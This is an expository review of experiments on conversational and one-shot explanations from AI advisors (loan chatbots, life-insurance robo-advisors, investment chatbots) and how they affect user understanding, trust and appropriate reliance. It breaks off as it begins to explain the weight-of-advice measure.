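# Letting users question an AI advisor: effects on understanding, trust and empowerment

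## What dialogic explanations are and how their effects are measured

Software that advises people on loans, insurance or medical care often comes with an explanation of its advice. The field that builds and tests these explanations is called explainable AI (XAI). Most XAI research concerns one-shot explanations, such as a chart, a list of reasons or a paragraph, which the system shows once in a fixed form and users cannot ask about. In a dialogic explanation, the user can ask questions over several turns, and the system or a person answers them. Experiments that compare the two measure what users understand afterwards, how much they trust the system, and whether they can tell its good advice from its bad.

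Suppose a bank's model refuses a loan to a woman who earns 2,400 euros a month. She asks the bank's chatbot why, and it replies that her missing credit history counted most against her, followed by her income. She asks whether earning 200 euros more a month would change the decision. The chatbot says it would not, and when she asks how much more she would need, it answers 450 euros. A one-shot explanation, such as a letter with a bar chart of these factors, would give her the same information as the chatbot's first reply, but she could not ask it how a higher income would affect the decision.

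### How a chatbot gets from a question to an answer

The chatbot and the loan model are separate programs, so the chatbot has to get its answers from the model. It first classifies the question, since "why?" and "what if I earned more?" call for different information. It then selects an explanation method that yields that information and runs it on the loan model, with this applicant's details as input. Finally, it puts the result into words, often with a chart.

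The usual way to answer "why?" is feature attribution, which scores how much each input contributed to the model's output. Suppose the model gives every applicant a score between 0 and 1 and approves at 0.50. The average applicant gets 0.62 and this one gets 0.41. SHAP, a common attribution method, divides the gap of −0.21 among the inputs. It might assign −0.14 to the missing credit history, −0.09 to income, −0.03 to the size of the loan and +0.05 to her steady job. The chatbot's first reply names the two inputs that lowered her score the most.

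To learn what would have got her the loan, she needs a counterfactual explanation, which states a change in the inputs that would have changed the model's output, usually the smallest change the method can find. Here, an income of 2,850 euros would have raised her score to 0.50. Her question about 200 euros more is even simpler to answer. The chatbot sets the income field to 2,600, runs the loan model again and gets 0.45, which is still a refusal. All of these answers describe the current model, and none of them commits the bank to lending her money next year, when she may earn more and the bank may use a different model.

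He, Aishwarya and Gadiraju (2025), in *Is Conversational XAI All You Need?*, connected five explanation methods to a loan chatbot in this way and built two versions of the step that classifies questions. In one, users pick their question from a menu, so the software doesn't need to interpret it. In the other, OpenAI's language model GPT-4 interprets what the user types, chooses the method and writes up the result.

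The selecting step needs a plan for matching explanation methods to questions, and *Tell me more* (Wijekoon, Corsar and colleagues, 2024) provides one. It groups questions by the user's purpose. A loan applicant who wants to know how the decision was made gets a feature attribution, and one who wants to change the outcome gets a counterfactual. After receiving the recommended type of explanation, the user can ask for something that completes it, a different explanation in its place, or a check on it. In the paper's sample conversation, the applicant receives a counterfactual and asks for a check before acting on it. The chatbot responds with the most similar earlier cases.

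To test the follow-ups, Wijekoon and colleagues recruited 54 people online to play loan applicants, 29 using the chatbot with follow-ups and 25 using the same chatbot without them. The group with follow-ups reported higher satisfaction on a questionnaire and spent about 18 minutes on average, compared with under 13 for the other group. Participants did not have to decide whether to accept right or wrong advice, so the results cover only satisfaction and time.

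Errors can occur at any of the four steps. The chatbot may misread the question, the explanation method may describe the model only roughly, and the wording can lose or add something. Mathur and Desai (2026), in *Explanations as Dialogues*, give the example of a hospital risk score where the chart entry "prior admissions = +0.78" becomes a sentence saying that past hospital visits were the strongest factor. The sentence is easier to read and keeps the ranking, but it omits the size of the effect. Researchers use the term faithfulness for how accurately an explanation reports what actually produced the output. A chatbot that runs an explanation method on the model at least bases its answer on a computation, whereas a language model that explains its own advice can write a plausible reason without running such a method.

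### The case for dialogue from human explanation

*Explanation in Human-AI Systems* (2019), a literature review, finds broad agreement across disciplines that explanation is a conversation, and traces the idea to work on expert systems in 1988. Much of the argument for this view comes from psychologists who studied how people explain things to each other.

One of them, Hilton (1991), observes that a "why" question usually leaves unstated the alternative the asker has in mind. For example, someone might ask why the United States dropped the atom bomb on Japan. If she means "on Japan in 1945, rather than on North Korea in 1951", a good answer is that in 1945 the United States had no nuclear retaliation to fear from Japan's allies. If she means "rather than carrying on with conventional bombing", that answer is still true but useless to her. Hilton adds that causal explanations have to follow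 the philosopher Paul Grice's rules for conversation, which require them to be true, informative, relevant and clear. Whether an explanation is informative or relevant depends on what the listener already knows.

*Attribution in conversational context* tested experimentally how shared knowledge affects the explanations people give. Its results support the view that people identify "the cause" as whatever was abnormal in the situation, rather than whatever regularly accompanies the effect. Unexpectedly, people who monitor their own social behaviour closely were no more likely than others to tailor their explanations to what the questioner knew, and if anything were less likely to. So people are not uniformly good at guessing what a listener doesn't know, which makes it more valuable that listeners can say what they need explained.

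Miller (2018) applied this research to AI in *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence*. From more than 250 publications, he drew several findings that he thought most AI researchers did not know. People ask why one thing happened instead of another. They expect one or two causes, selected from a possibly infinite number, and statistical generalisations do not satisfy them unless accompanied by a cause. Explanation is also social, because explainers adapt it to what they think the listener believes. Miller also warned that the experts who build models are badly placed to judge which explanations help lay people.

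The refused loan gives a fairly strong argument for dialogue. "Why did you refuse me?" can mean "instead of approving me", "when you approved my brother" or "when you approved me last year", and each needs a different answer. The designer of a letter has to guess in advance which comparison every applicant has in mind, but in a conversation an applicant who gets the wrong answer can ask again.

This argument has a gap, however, because the research describes people talking to people. A human explainer who hears a follow-up question revises their picture of the listener, but a menu chatbot does not. Mathur and Desai illustrate the gap with an invented scenario in which a 72-year-old woman asks a health app what it found worrying. The app replies with average blood pressure readings and a medication adherence score, which are accurate but don't help her. She reads the reply twice, puts the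 phone down and never mentions it to her doctor.

Grice's rules also give a reason for caution, because people in conversation generally assume that what they hear is meant to be true and relevant. If they carry that assumption over to a chatbot, they may give its answers more credit than they would give a chart. Mathur and Desai raise a similar worry about a travel assistant that cites a user's earlier remarks as its reasons. The user cannot tell whether those remarks shaped the recommendation or whether the software assembled them afterwards. These scenarios are not experimental evidence, but they show why more trust cannot count as a success until one knows whether the advice deserved it.

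### Selective, mutable and dialogic explanations

Conversation is only one way to make an explanation interactive. Bertrand, Viard and colleagues (2023), in *On Selective, Mutable and Dialogic XAI*, reviewed 48 studies in which people used interactive explanations, and sorted the techniques by their role in a person's thinking. Selective techniques let the user choose what to look at. One example is an explanation dashboard, a screen where the user picks among several explanations with tabs or controls, without conversation. Mutable techniques let the user change something, such as the income on the loan form, and see the effect. Dialogic techniques involve an exchange of questions and answers.

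A single system can combine all of these. The loan applicant who asks the chatbot about earning 200 euros more is changing an input through conversation, and she could do the same with a slider on a dashboard. If a chatbot does better than a static chart in an experiment, the benefit may come from being able to change inputs, or simply from getting more information, and have little to do with the conversation. An experiment can isolate the effect of conversation by comparing the chatbot with a dashboard that offers the same methods, but not by comparing it with a single chart.

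Across the 48 studies, Bertrand and colleagues found that interactive explanations made people rate the explanations as more useful and improved the joint performance of person and AI, but took more time. The studies conflicted on cognitive load, the mental effort that a task demands, and on overconfidence. A conversation could reduce effort by presenting less at once than a full chart, or increase it because the user has to think up the questions and remember the earlier answers. The conflict over overconfidence is more troubling, because overconfident users are the ones who would miss an error.

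*Towards Human-centered Design of Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)* (2024), a survey of empirical studies, also reports mixed findings on whether interactive explanations improve understanding. It describes one study in which they may have reinforced people's biases and improved performance only a little.

The favourable results in the 48-study review cover all three groups of techniques, so they do not show that dialogue in particular helps. The review also appeared in April 2023, too early to include many studies of chatbots built on large language models. Joint performance is an average over good and bad advice, so it can rise while users get worse at catching errors, provided the system is right often enough.

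### Trust, reliance, understanding and empowerment

Trust is the user's belief that the system is competent and acts in her interest. Experimenters usually measure it with a questionnaire. Reliance is what she does with the advice, measured by whether her decision follows it. *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice* (Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues, 2023) illustrates the difference with a bank adviser. A customer may distrust the adviser and still conclude that following his advice is her best option, or she may trust him in general but reject what he says in a particular case.

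What people report about their reliance on an AI system is only loosely related to how often they follow its recommendations. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) found a correlation of 0.425 between the two, so the self-reports accounted for about 18% of the variation in behaviour. A questionnaire is therefore a poor substitute for observing what people decide. Raees and Papangelis (2026), in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, reach the same conclusion from a review of 22 studies, noting that users can express high trust in a system that happens to agree with them, which does not show whether they would notice a mistake.

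Understanding also needs to be divided, into objective and perceived understanding. Objective understanding is what a test can show, for instance by asking users to predict the model's output for a new applicant. Another test, used by He and colleagues, compares the three features that users name as most important with the ranking from feature attribution. Perceived understanding is how well users say they understand. When people believe they understand how something works better than they do, psychologists call this an illusion of explanatory depth. A dialogue could plausibly produce this illusion, because users who receive fluent answers to their questions may feel well informed even if they never asked an important one.

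Empowerment means the user's ability to reach and defend an informed decision of her own. This differs from feeling in control, which a user might feel just because she can ask questions, even if the answers are poor. Experimenters rarely measure empowerment directly. Raees and Papangelis note that few studies look at whether users can contest or change the advice, or whether people lose skills by relying on it. Experimenters can measure part of empowerment by counting how often users who were right stay right when the system disagrees. The measures below do not cover whether a user could justify her decision to somebody else.

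### Two fractions for appropriate reliance

Appropriate reliance means following advice when it is right and rejecting it when it is wrong. The simplest behavioural measure, the agreement fraction, is the share of final decisions that match the advice. It does not depend on whether the advice was right, so both good judgement and over-reliance (following wrong advice) can raise it.

Schemmer and colleagues proposed a finer measure, in which the participant decides each case alone, sees the advice, and then decides again. Of the 22 studies that Raees and Papangelis reviewed, 20 used such a sequence. Schemmer and colleagues excluded every case in which the first decision already matched the advice, because it is impossible to tell whether the participant then relied on the system or on herself. They calculated two fractions from the remaining cases.

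**Relative AI reliance (RAIR)** = cases in which the user switched to the right advice ÷ all cases in which the user was first wrong and the AI right

**Relative self-reliance (RSR)** = cases in which the user held firm ÷ all cases in which the user was first right and the AI wrong

RAIR and RSR both range from 0 to 1. A user who accepts all advice scores 1 on RAIR and 0 on RSR, and a user who ignores all advice scores the reverse. A user can therefore score high on one measure without judging the advice, but scoring high on both requires telling good advice from bad.

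The table shows ten invented loan decisions in which a bank clerk, helped by an AI adviser, has to approve or refuse a loan. It gives her first decision, the AI's advice, and her final decision in two conditions, one with a one-shot explanation and one with a dialogic explanation. Her first decisions and the advice are the same in both conditions.

| Case | Her first decision | AI advice | Final, one-shot | Final, dialogic |
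|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | right | right | right | right |
| 2 | right | right | right | right |
| 3 | wrong | wrong | wrong | wrong |
| 4 | wrong | right | right | right |
| 5 | wrong | right | right | right |
| 6 | wrong | right | wrong | right |
| 7 | wrong | right | wrong | wrong |
| 8 | right | wrong | right | right |
| 9 | right | wrong | right | wrong |
| 10 | right | wrong | wrong | wrong |

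In cases 4 to 7, she was wrong and the AI was right. She switches to the AI's answer in two of these four cases with the one-shot explanation, a RAIR of 50%, and in three with the dialogue, a RAIR of 75%. In cases 8 to 10, she was right and the AI was wrong. She keeps her answer in two of these three cases with the one-shot explanation, an RSR of 67%, and in one with the dialogue, an RSR of 33%.

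Her agreement with the advice rises from six decisions in ten to eight, which on its own would suggest that the dialogue made the advice more convincing and more useful. Her accuracy stays at six in ten because she now gets case 6 right and case 9 wrong, so an experimenter who reported only accuracy would find no effect. Neither measure shows that she now gives up a correct decision twice as often as before.

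The fractions can be imprecise because they rest on few cases. In the example, RSR rests on three, so a single change of mind moves it by 33 percentage points. Real experiments have the same problem. He and colleagues gave each participant ten loan decisions with advice that was right 70% of the time, so each participant's RSR could rest on at most three cases. Averages over many participants are steadier, but small differences in RSR between two groups still deserve little weight.

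Schemmer and colleagues tested the measure on 200 people who had to spot fake hotel reviews, with advice that was wrong half the time. One group saw only the advice, and the other also saw a one-shot explanation that highlighted the words behind it. RAIR was 30% without the explanation and 39% with it, a difference at the edge of statistical significance. RSR was 72% without it and 69% with it, too small a difference to tell whether the explanation had an effect. Average trust was almost the same in both groups, at 4.45 and 4.40 on a seven-point scale, so trust scores alone would not have shown the change in behaviour.

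In other experiments, RAIR and RSR have moved in opposite directions, as they do in the invented table. *Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance* (2024) compared several kinds of explanation. Explanations that included examples led to a higher RAIR than those based on features alone, and a lower RSR than no explanation. The size of both effects is uncertain, and the drop in RSR could be as small as 1% or as large as 25%.

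Some researchers combine everything into one score for appropriate reliance, which can mislead in much the same way as agreement. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), written explanations raised such a score by 2.1 percentage points in one comparison and 3.8 in another. But participants overrode wrong advice about as often with explanations (37.7% of the time) as without (40.0%), and explanations did not change how often they followed right advice measurably more or less than wrong advice. When most of the advice is right, a combined score can rise simply because people follow all advice more often. The paper cautions against interpreting the gain as evidence that participants got better at telling good advice from bad.

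## A life-insurance advisor whose conversational explanations raised trust

Insurance advisors in Europe have a legal duty to explain their advice. The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2016/97* (2016) requires them to make a personalised recommendation and explain why the product fits the client's needs better than others. They must also describe the product clearly enough for the client to make an "informed decision". In France, *Article L522-5 of the French Insurance Code* requires the seller to ask about the client's finances, investment goals and financial knowledge, and then state in writing why the proposed contract is appropriate.

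The duty also covers robo-advisors, websites that ask a client a series of questions and calculate an investment plan from the answers. According to Télécom Paris, a French engineering school, the explanations these sites give are often generic or evasive, in some cases because reasons are hard to generate automatically in real time.

Life insurance in France (*assurance-vie*) is largely a tax-efficient way to save. The client divides the money between a "euro fund", which protects the capital but earns little, and riskier investments such as bonds and stocks. The advice is therefore about how much risk to take, and a bad recommendation might put most of a cautious saver's money into stocks.

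Bertrand, Eagan and Maxwell (2023), in *Questioning the ability of feature-based explanations to empower non-experts*, examined whether legally required explanations help clients decide. They first studied what non-expert users and regulators wanted from an explanation. They then built Robex, a fictitious life-insurance robo-advisor, and used it to test several explanation formats, including one they called dialogic.

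### What users and supervisors wanted

Bertrand (2023) summarised the views of users and supervisors in *Quel degré de contrôle*, a talk hosted by the French financial supervisor ACPR. Users were concerned about whether they could follow an explanation, and about their own lack of financial knowledge and engagement. Supervisors thought more about risk. They found the existing tools too complex even for the intermediaries who sell the contracts, and considered explanations based on the client's characteristics a suitable way to justify advice.

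The supervisors' preferred explanation does not obviously solve the users' problem. A chart might show a client that her long investment horizon raised her plan's risk level and her dislike of losses lowered it. But if she doesn't know what a euro fund is, she still can't judge the plan, and the chart gives her no way to ask.

### The experiment

Robex's algorithm followed rules and did not use machine learning. Bertrand's *Towards Informed Decision-making*, an earlier presentation of the project, describes these rules as based on discussions with ACPR inspectors and on their documents. The client reported her age, goal, investment horizon, risk aversion, financial knowledge and experience, the amount she wanted to invest and its share of her financial wealth. Each answer contributed to a risk score through a fixed coefficient. The designers could therefore read each answer's weight directly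 from the rules, without an approximation method such as SHAP.

The experiment had 256 participants, whom the researchers recruited and paid through Lucid, a supplier of online survey participants. They answered Robex's questions, saw a summary of their profile and received a recommended plan. The researchers divided them into eight groups of 32, by combining four formats with two kinds of recommendation:

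- no explanation;
- a fixed graphic;
- an adjustable, or mutable, graphic;
- a conversational explanation.

In each format, one group received a correct recommendation and the other an incorrect one. All three explanations linked the client's characteristics to the proposed contract, defined important terms and described the effect of the more complicated inputs.

According to the flow chart in Bertrand's slides, all eight groups, including the comparison group, received descriptions and definitions with the recommendation. If that is right, participants without an explanation lacked only the reasons for the advice, and the experiment tested whether reasons help people who already have the basic product information.

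### How far users could ask their own questions

There is little evidence that participants could question Robex, although the name "dialogic" suggests it. Bertrand and colleagues gloss "dialogic" as "more textual" and "graphical" as "more visual", and they describe all the formats as hybrids of text and images. In slides, Bertrand calls the dialogic format conversational and lists its contents, but mentions neither questions typed by users nor any count of questions asked. Any exchange was with software that followed fixed rules, and no person or language model was available to answer an unforeseen question.

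Robex may have looked like the exchanges that Bertrand and colleagues called dialogic in their review of interactive explanations, without giving users much control over the conversation. A client who wondered what would happen if she needed her money back in three years might have had no way to ask. The experiment is therefore better evidence about explanations worded and laid out as a conversation than about the freedom to ask questions.

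### What participants answered

After seeing the plan, participants judged whether it suited them and explained their choice in their own words. They then answered test questions and rated statements. The table paraphrases the items from the slides.

| Measure | Items |
|---|---|
| Acceptance | Robex's proposal seems suited, or does not seem suited, to my situation |
| Understanding of the recommendation | The share of the plan in euro funds; its risk on a scale from 1 to 5; the distinctive feature of a euro fund |
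| Understanding of the explanation | The personal factor that weighed most; the effect of the share of wealth already in risky products; the effect of the investment goal |
| Trust | Robex acts in my best interest; wants to understand my needs; is competent at recommending life insurance; has the expertise to understand my needs; does its job as an adviser very well; I would need a human adviser to help me choose |

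Other items covered mental effort and engagement.

In this experiment, participants accepted a recommendation by calling the plan suitable, and they did not have to buy it. They made no decision of their own before seeing the advice, so the researchers could not calculate RAIR and RSR and had to compare groups instead. An explanation that improves appropriate reliance should raise acceptance among people who received a correct recommendation and lower it among people who received an incorrect one.

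The questions about the recommendation are a somewhat odd way to test an explanation of reasons, since someone can learn that her age and goals determined the plan and still not remember what share of it went into euro funds. The questions about the explanation fit its content better, but they are of little use for comparing explained with unexplained advice, because a group that never saw an explanation has no fair chance of answering them.

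The slides list the illusion of explanatory depth among the dangers of explanations, but the final measures don't include participants' ratings of their own understanding. The earlier presentation shows that Bertrand had planned to collect these ratings. Without them, the experiment can't show whether the conversational format made people overestimate their understanding.

### More trust without better decisions

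Bertrand and colleagues found that explanations did not improve understanding or appropriate reliance compared with no explanation. The conversational format did increase trust in Robex's recommendations, "sometimes to the users' detriment". In its account of Bertrand's talk, Télécom Paris went further and called the explanations counterproductive because they could make people overconfident in unsuitable proposals.

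The researchers tested for these effects with a two-way analysis of variance, which checks whether average scores differ by format, by the correctness of the advice, or by the combination of the two. They then used Tukey's test, which compares the groups in pairs and corrects for the number of comparisons. Bertrand's slides mark the significance of the differences but give no averages or acceptance rates. Their key also includes a mark for p-values up to 0.07, above the usual cut-off of 0.05. The slides therefore support the direction of the trust effect but don't show its size.

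Participants who received an incorrect recommendation understood it less well than others understood a correct one, but they did not necessarily reject it. Education level affected both how well people understood the incorrect recommendation and whether they accepted it. One possible explanation for the poor understanding and the acceptance, which the experiment did not test, is that people filled gaps in their attention with what they expected to see. For example, a saver who has just described herself as cautious may assume that the plan is cautious too. If it is actually invested heavily in stocks, she will misjudge its risk and see no reason to reject it.

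The abstract's wording needs careful reading, because higher trust in bad advice is not quite the same as following it more often. Five of the six trust items concern Robex's motives and abilities, and the sixth concerns the need for a human adviser. A participant could rate Robex as competent and still find this plan unsuitable. Even so, if an explanation helps her notice that the plan is unsuitable, her trust should fall, or at least not rise. A format that raises her trust anyway works against one of the purposes Bertrand attributes to the law, to let clients calibrate their trust.

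### Why a conversation might raise trust

Bertrand suggested that people may trust conversational explanations more because the format is familiar, or because they treat software that converses as if it were human. She also noted that the graphical explanations were more concise but sometimes hard to read. If participants struggled with the charts, the text may have gained trust simply because it was easier to use.

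The design cannot separate these possibilities, because the conversational groups differed from the graphical ones in the amount of text, the layout and possibly the tone. A group that read the same words as a plain paragraph would have shown whether text alone was enough. Another group that had a conversation in a deliberately impersonal style would have helped to isolate the effect of human-likeness.

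The trust questionnaire gives some support to the idea that human-likeness raised trust. To agree that Robex "wants to understand my needs", a person has to treat the software as having wishes, which is easier after a conversational explanation than after a bar chart. Human-likeness would be the likelier cause if the gain in trust came mostly from this item and the one about the client's best interest. If the competence items contributed equally, easier reading would still be a plausible cause. Other researchers have found higher trust in conversational robo-advisors that do not explain their advice, which also suggests that conversation can raise trust without giving reasons.

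Bertrand presented the result as qualifying an earlier study by Szymanski and colleagues, in which people understood textual explanations better but found them less attractive, and combinations of text and graphics worked best. In Robex, a more textual format did not improve understanding compared with no explanation, but people trusted that format more.

### Small groups and an imaginary purchase

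The finding that explanations did not help is weaker than it sounds, because the groups were small. If 33% of clients accepted an incorrect plan with one format and 67% with another, an experiment with 32 people in each group would detect the difference only about four times in five. It would miss a difference of 20 percentage points more often than not. Bertrand's earlier plan called for 600 participants in three groups, or about 200 in each if the groups were equal. An experiment of that size would rarely have missed a 20-point difference.

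To compare formats alone, the researchers could pool the correct and incorrect recommendations, which gives 64 people per format. Pooling helps in estimating the general effect on trust, but the more worrying claim, that trust rose when the advice was wrong, depends on the smaller groups. Significant results from small experiments also tend to overstate the true effect, because only a large observed difference can reach significance. It is reasonable to believe that the conversational format raised trust to some degree, but the study gives much weaker support for concluding that no explanation of this type can improve understanding.

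Another problem is that the purchase was imaginary. Participants described their own circumstances, so the plan was about them, but they were paid whether or not they read the explanation carefully. Someone about to invest €20,000 has more reason to look for a mistake, so real clients might learn more from the explanation than these participants did. Or they might arrive with firmer ideas of what they want and ignore it.

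### A field trial with real clients

The working paper *Algorithmic Transparency and Portfolio Choices* (Boulu-Reshef, Direr and Louafi, 2026) reports a randomised trial of explanations on the website of an unnamed leading French robo-advisor. Over 105 days, 3,856 clients investing their own money signed 4,645 life-insurance contracts. The website showed a graphical explanation for 2,291 of these contracts and none for the other 2,354.

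Each client filled in a questionnaire, and the algorithm assigned a risk profile from 2 to 10. Profile 2 puts 70% of the money into euro funds, while profile 10 puts everything into stocks. The client could accept the assigned profile or open a panel to compare the alternatives and choose another.

The explanation was a one-shot bar chart showing the importance of factors such as the client's investment horizon, need for ready cash, attitude to risk and financial capacity. The weights came from the robo-advisor's own scoring rules, so the chart was faithful to the algorithm. But the bars were averages over all users with the same risk profile, so they described a typical member of that group more than the individual client. The chart did not show a client which of her own answers had put her in profile 8, for example.

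Clients accepted the recommended profile in 54.63% of cases without the chart and 55.26% with it (p = 0.666). The samples were large enough to rule out an increase of more than about four percentage points. The chart also did not measurably change how far the other clients moved from the recommendation, or how often they opened the panel and tried other profiles. In simpler versions of the analysis, desktop users who chose a safer plan than recommended moved further down the scale if they had seen the chart, but this difference was no longer significant once the researchers accounted for previous use of the platform.

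Many clients seem to have made up their minds in advance. In the 2,093 cases where clients rejected the recommended profile, they chose a riskier one 1,645 times and a safer one 448 times. Among those who rejected profile 8, 74% of the group without the chart and 72% of the group with it chose profile 10, the all-stock plan. A chart of the reasons for holding 70% in stocks is of little use to a client who has already decided to hold only stocks.

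The client's device and experience predicted acceptance better than the explanation did. The odds of accepting were about 37% higher on a phone than on a computer, and about 39% higher for first-time users than for returning ones. Boulu-Reshef and colleagues did not assign devices or experience at random, so these differences may reflect the kind of people who invest by phone or are new to the platform.

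The researchers did not preregister the trial, and they designed the chart with the company, though they kept control of the analysis. They had data only on clients who signed a contract, so any doubtful clients whom the chart persuaded to leave the site would be missing from the comparison. The two groups signed similar numbers of contracts, which makes a large effect of this kind unlikely if the website assigned clients evenly.

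### What the field trial adds to Robex

The trial used far larger groups and real money, and it supports the view that a static graphic showing the reasons for advice does little to change what clients decide. No client received a conversational explanation, so the trial can't confirm or refute the finding about those. Boulu-Reshef and colleagues also didn't measure trust or understanding.

The researchers also did not deliberately give anyone a wrong recommendation. Their main outcome was acceptance, whereas the Robex experiment measured whether people accepted the right plans and rejected the wrong ones. The chart could have led some clients to accept good recommendations and others to reject poor ones, leaving the average unchanged. There is little sign of this, since acceptance followed an almost identical pattern across the risk profiles in both groups, but the trial had no independent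 standard for which recommendations were good.

Boulu-Reshef and colleagues suggest that comparisons with similar clients may need interactive, personalised or narrative additions to have an effect. The Robex result is a reason to test such additions with bad advice as well as good, because we can't tell whether people rely on an advisor too much just from whether they accept its advice.

*Quatre essais sur l'Homo numericus* (Louafi, 2026), a doctoral thesis that includes the field trial, reports other experiments consistent with explanations changing attitudes more readily than behaviour. In one, explanations of music recommendations gave listeners more accurate beliefs about the system but did not reliably change what they played on average. In another, explanations slightly increased people's willingness to hand decisions to algorithms, mainly by improving their attitude towards the systems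 and less by changing their beliefs about how the systems worked. This resembles the result for Robex, which raised trust without improving understanding, although the music explanations did improve beliefs.

The legal duty to give reasons can still be useful despite these results. Bertrand identified three purposes behind it: to help clients understand, to let them calibrate their trust, and to make distributors more accountable. After presenting her results, she put question marks beside understanding and trust but not accountability. Written reasons give supervisors a record they can use to find unsuitable advice that the client did not recognise.

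France has revised the duty since the Robex study, including through the Ministère de l’Économie's *Arrêté du 12 juin 2024 améliorant l’exercice du devoir de conseil* (2024), an order on life-insurance advice. An amended Article L522-5 has applied since 24 October 2024, according to Testamento's summary of an industry round table (2026). Sellers must now also give reasons when they advise an existing client to reallocate her money.

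## Financial and estimation advice given in conversation

The conversational version of Robex gave clients reasons as well as a conversation, so either could have raised their trust. Testing whether conversation makes people accept advice without added explanation requires keeping the content fixed and changing only how client and software communicate. *Conversational robo advisors as surrogates of trust* (Hildebrand and Bergner, 2020) reports four such experiments with people who already invested their own money.

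### The same questions as a form and as a chat

Robo-advisors usually ask about a client's finances, goals and attitude to risk in a web form. Hildebrand and Bergner asked the same questions, in the same order, in a chat window where the software and client took turns. One version of the chat added nothing else, while another also acknowledged the answers ("Great, thanks!") and displayed emoticons. Because the software asked and the clients answered, the chat gave them no more reasons for the recommendation than the form did. The paper appeared in November 2020, two years before the release of ChatGPT, and its chats followed a fixed script of questions.

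The researchers were mainly interested in affective trust, which rests on felt goodwill, rather than cognitive trust, which rests on a judgement of competence. They measured affective trust with three statements rated from 1 to 7, including one that the system "displayed a warm and caring attitude toward me". In the first experiment, with 307 people, the average was 3.27 for the form, 3.90 for the plain chat and 4.37 for the chat with acknowledgements and emoticons. Taking turns alone therefore made the software seem warmer, even though it had only asked people about their own finances. Participants also thought the company behind either chat was more concerned for their welfare.

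The other three experiments compared the form with the friendlier chat and recorded what clients did with a recommendation.

| Clients' decision | Form | Chat |
|---|---|---|
| Share of play money invested in a portfolio that fitted the client (309 people) | 55.7% | 62.7% |
| Clients who accepted a portfolio opposite to their risk profile (154 people) | 40.0% | 73.4% |
| Share placed in higher-fee funds, no disclaimer (259 people across this row and the next) | 33.0% | 44.0% |
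| Share placed in higher-fee funds, after a disclaimer | 32.5% | 39.7% |

The second row is the most worrying. Hildebrand and Bergner gave clients who scored above the midpoint for risk-taking a portfolio meant to preserve capital, and gave everyone else an aggressive one made up mostly of stocks. Among the cautious clients, 71% accepted the aggressive portfolio from the chat and 38% from the form. The gap was similar for the risk-seeking clients (80% and 44%). The mismatched portfolio may not have been badly wrong for clients close to the midpoint, but that applies equally to both interfaces, so it can't explain the difference between them.

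In the experiment on fees, participants were first told that an ideal portfolio held 30% in actively managed funds. The system then recommended going above 30% to beat the market, although this would raise the annual fees. Participants who had used the form stayed close to 30%, while those who had used the chat went well above it. Some participants saw a prominent warning that the system might serve the company's interests. The warning had no significant effect, though it may have had a small one. Chat users who saw it put about four percentage points less into actively managed funds, but the groups were too small to tell whether this was chance.

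The chat moved people towards a worse decision in the other two experiments, but in the play-money experiment it may have moved them towards a better one. One participant, drawn at random, received 1% of any profit in real money, and nobody could lose real money, so there was little reason to hold coins back.

### Whether warmth caused the acceptance

Hildebrand and Bergner argue that the chat raised affective trust, which in turn raised acceptance. Their statistical models fit this account in all three experiments. In the experiment with mismatched portfolios, affective trust averaged 4.78 after the chat and 3.24 after the form, and clients with higher trust were more likely to accept.

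The models can't establish the order of events, though. Clients rated the software after making their decision, and a person who has just accepted a recommendation has a reason to think well of its source. The chat also took 288 seconds on average, compared with 162 for the form, and clients who had spent more time may have been less willing to discard the result.

The plain chat appeared only in the first experiment, where nobody made an investment decision. There is fairly good evidence that turn-taking alone raises trust, but the evidence on acceptance comes from a chatbot that combined turn-taking with friendly acknowledgements and emoticons. A plainer chatbot might have had a smaller effect on acceptance.

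The experiment in the second row also had no comparison group that received a suitable portfolio. The chat might have made clients more compliant in general, raising their acceptance of good advice by just as much. This seems more likely than the chat making bad advice especially attractive.

### An adviser that waits for a question

In those experiments, every client received a recommendation whether or not they wanted it. *Do Robo-Advisors Make Us Better Investors?* (Back, Morana and Spann, 2021) studied what happens when people have to request advice. It used an online trading game, run in May 2020 with 259 participants from LMU Munich's laboratory pool.

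Participants could trade six assets over ten rounds. In each round, every asset's price rose by 6% or fell by 5%. The best asset had a 60% chance of rising, for an expected gain of 0.6 × 6% − 0.4 × 5% = 1.6% per round. The worst had a 40% chance and an expected loss of 0.6%. Participants knew these probabilities but not which asset was which. An asset that has risen more often is more likely to be the best one, so the best strategy was to put everything into the asset with the highest price. Both advisers recommended this strategy.

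One adviser was a chatbot called Charles, with a human-looking picture. Participants could type "Can you help me?" to get the recommendation, ask Charles about past prices or make small talk. The other adviser was a button marked "Recommendation". Both came with the same short statement that the advice was based on an algorithm that used past prices, so Charles explained the advice no better than the button did.

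In an earlier experiment by the same researchers in December 2019, participants who could consult Charles finished with an average of 2,136 points, compared with 2,062 for those without an adviser. Participants with access to Charles were also less prone to the disposition effect, investors' tendency to sell assets that have gained value and keep those that have lost it.

People nevertheless requested advice from Charles less often than from the button, an average of 3.19 times per person compared with 4.71. Of the 130 people who had Charles, 41 never asked him for a recommendation, while 15 of the 129 with the button never pressed it. Among people who requested advice, those with Charles put 53% of the money they could have invested into the recommended asset and those with the button put in 48%, a difference that was not statistically significant (p = 0.26). The two groups ended with almost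 the same number of points.

Back and colleagues suggest that asking a human-like adviser for help feels more like giving up one's independence than pressing a button does. They doubt that the effort of typing was the cause, because the total number of messages sent to Charles was slightly higher than the total number of button presses. But a few talkative participants could have produced the high total, while others found it too much trouble to type at all.

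Participants found Charles more sociable than the button, giving him higher ratings on adjectives such as friendly, polite and interactive (an average of 5.25 against 4.94). They also thought he had more goodwill towards them, though their overall trust was not measurably higher. They felt somewhat less responsible for how their investments turned out. Back and colleagues see this as a benefit, since an investor who can blame the adviser finds it easier to sell at a loss. It is less welcome for empowerment, because a person who feels that a decision was partly someone else's may be less prepared to defend it.

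The Munich result qualifies the claim that sociable software makes people follow advice. Conversation may make people more likely to accept the advice they receive, yet lead them to seek less of it. The conversation also served a different purpose in each experiment. Hildebrand and Bergner's chatbot showed interest in the client by asking about her life, whereas Charles waited for her to speak first.

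### Measuring how far advice moves an estimate

When advice is a number, researchers can measure its influence more finely than by counting who accepts it. As for RAIR and RSR, the participant answers both before and after seeing the advice. The weight of advice is the part of the distance from her first estimate to the advice that she travelled:

**Weight of advice** = (final estimate − first estimate) ÷ (advice − first estimate)

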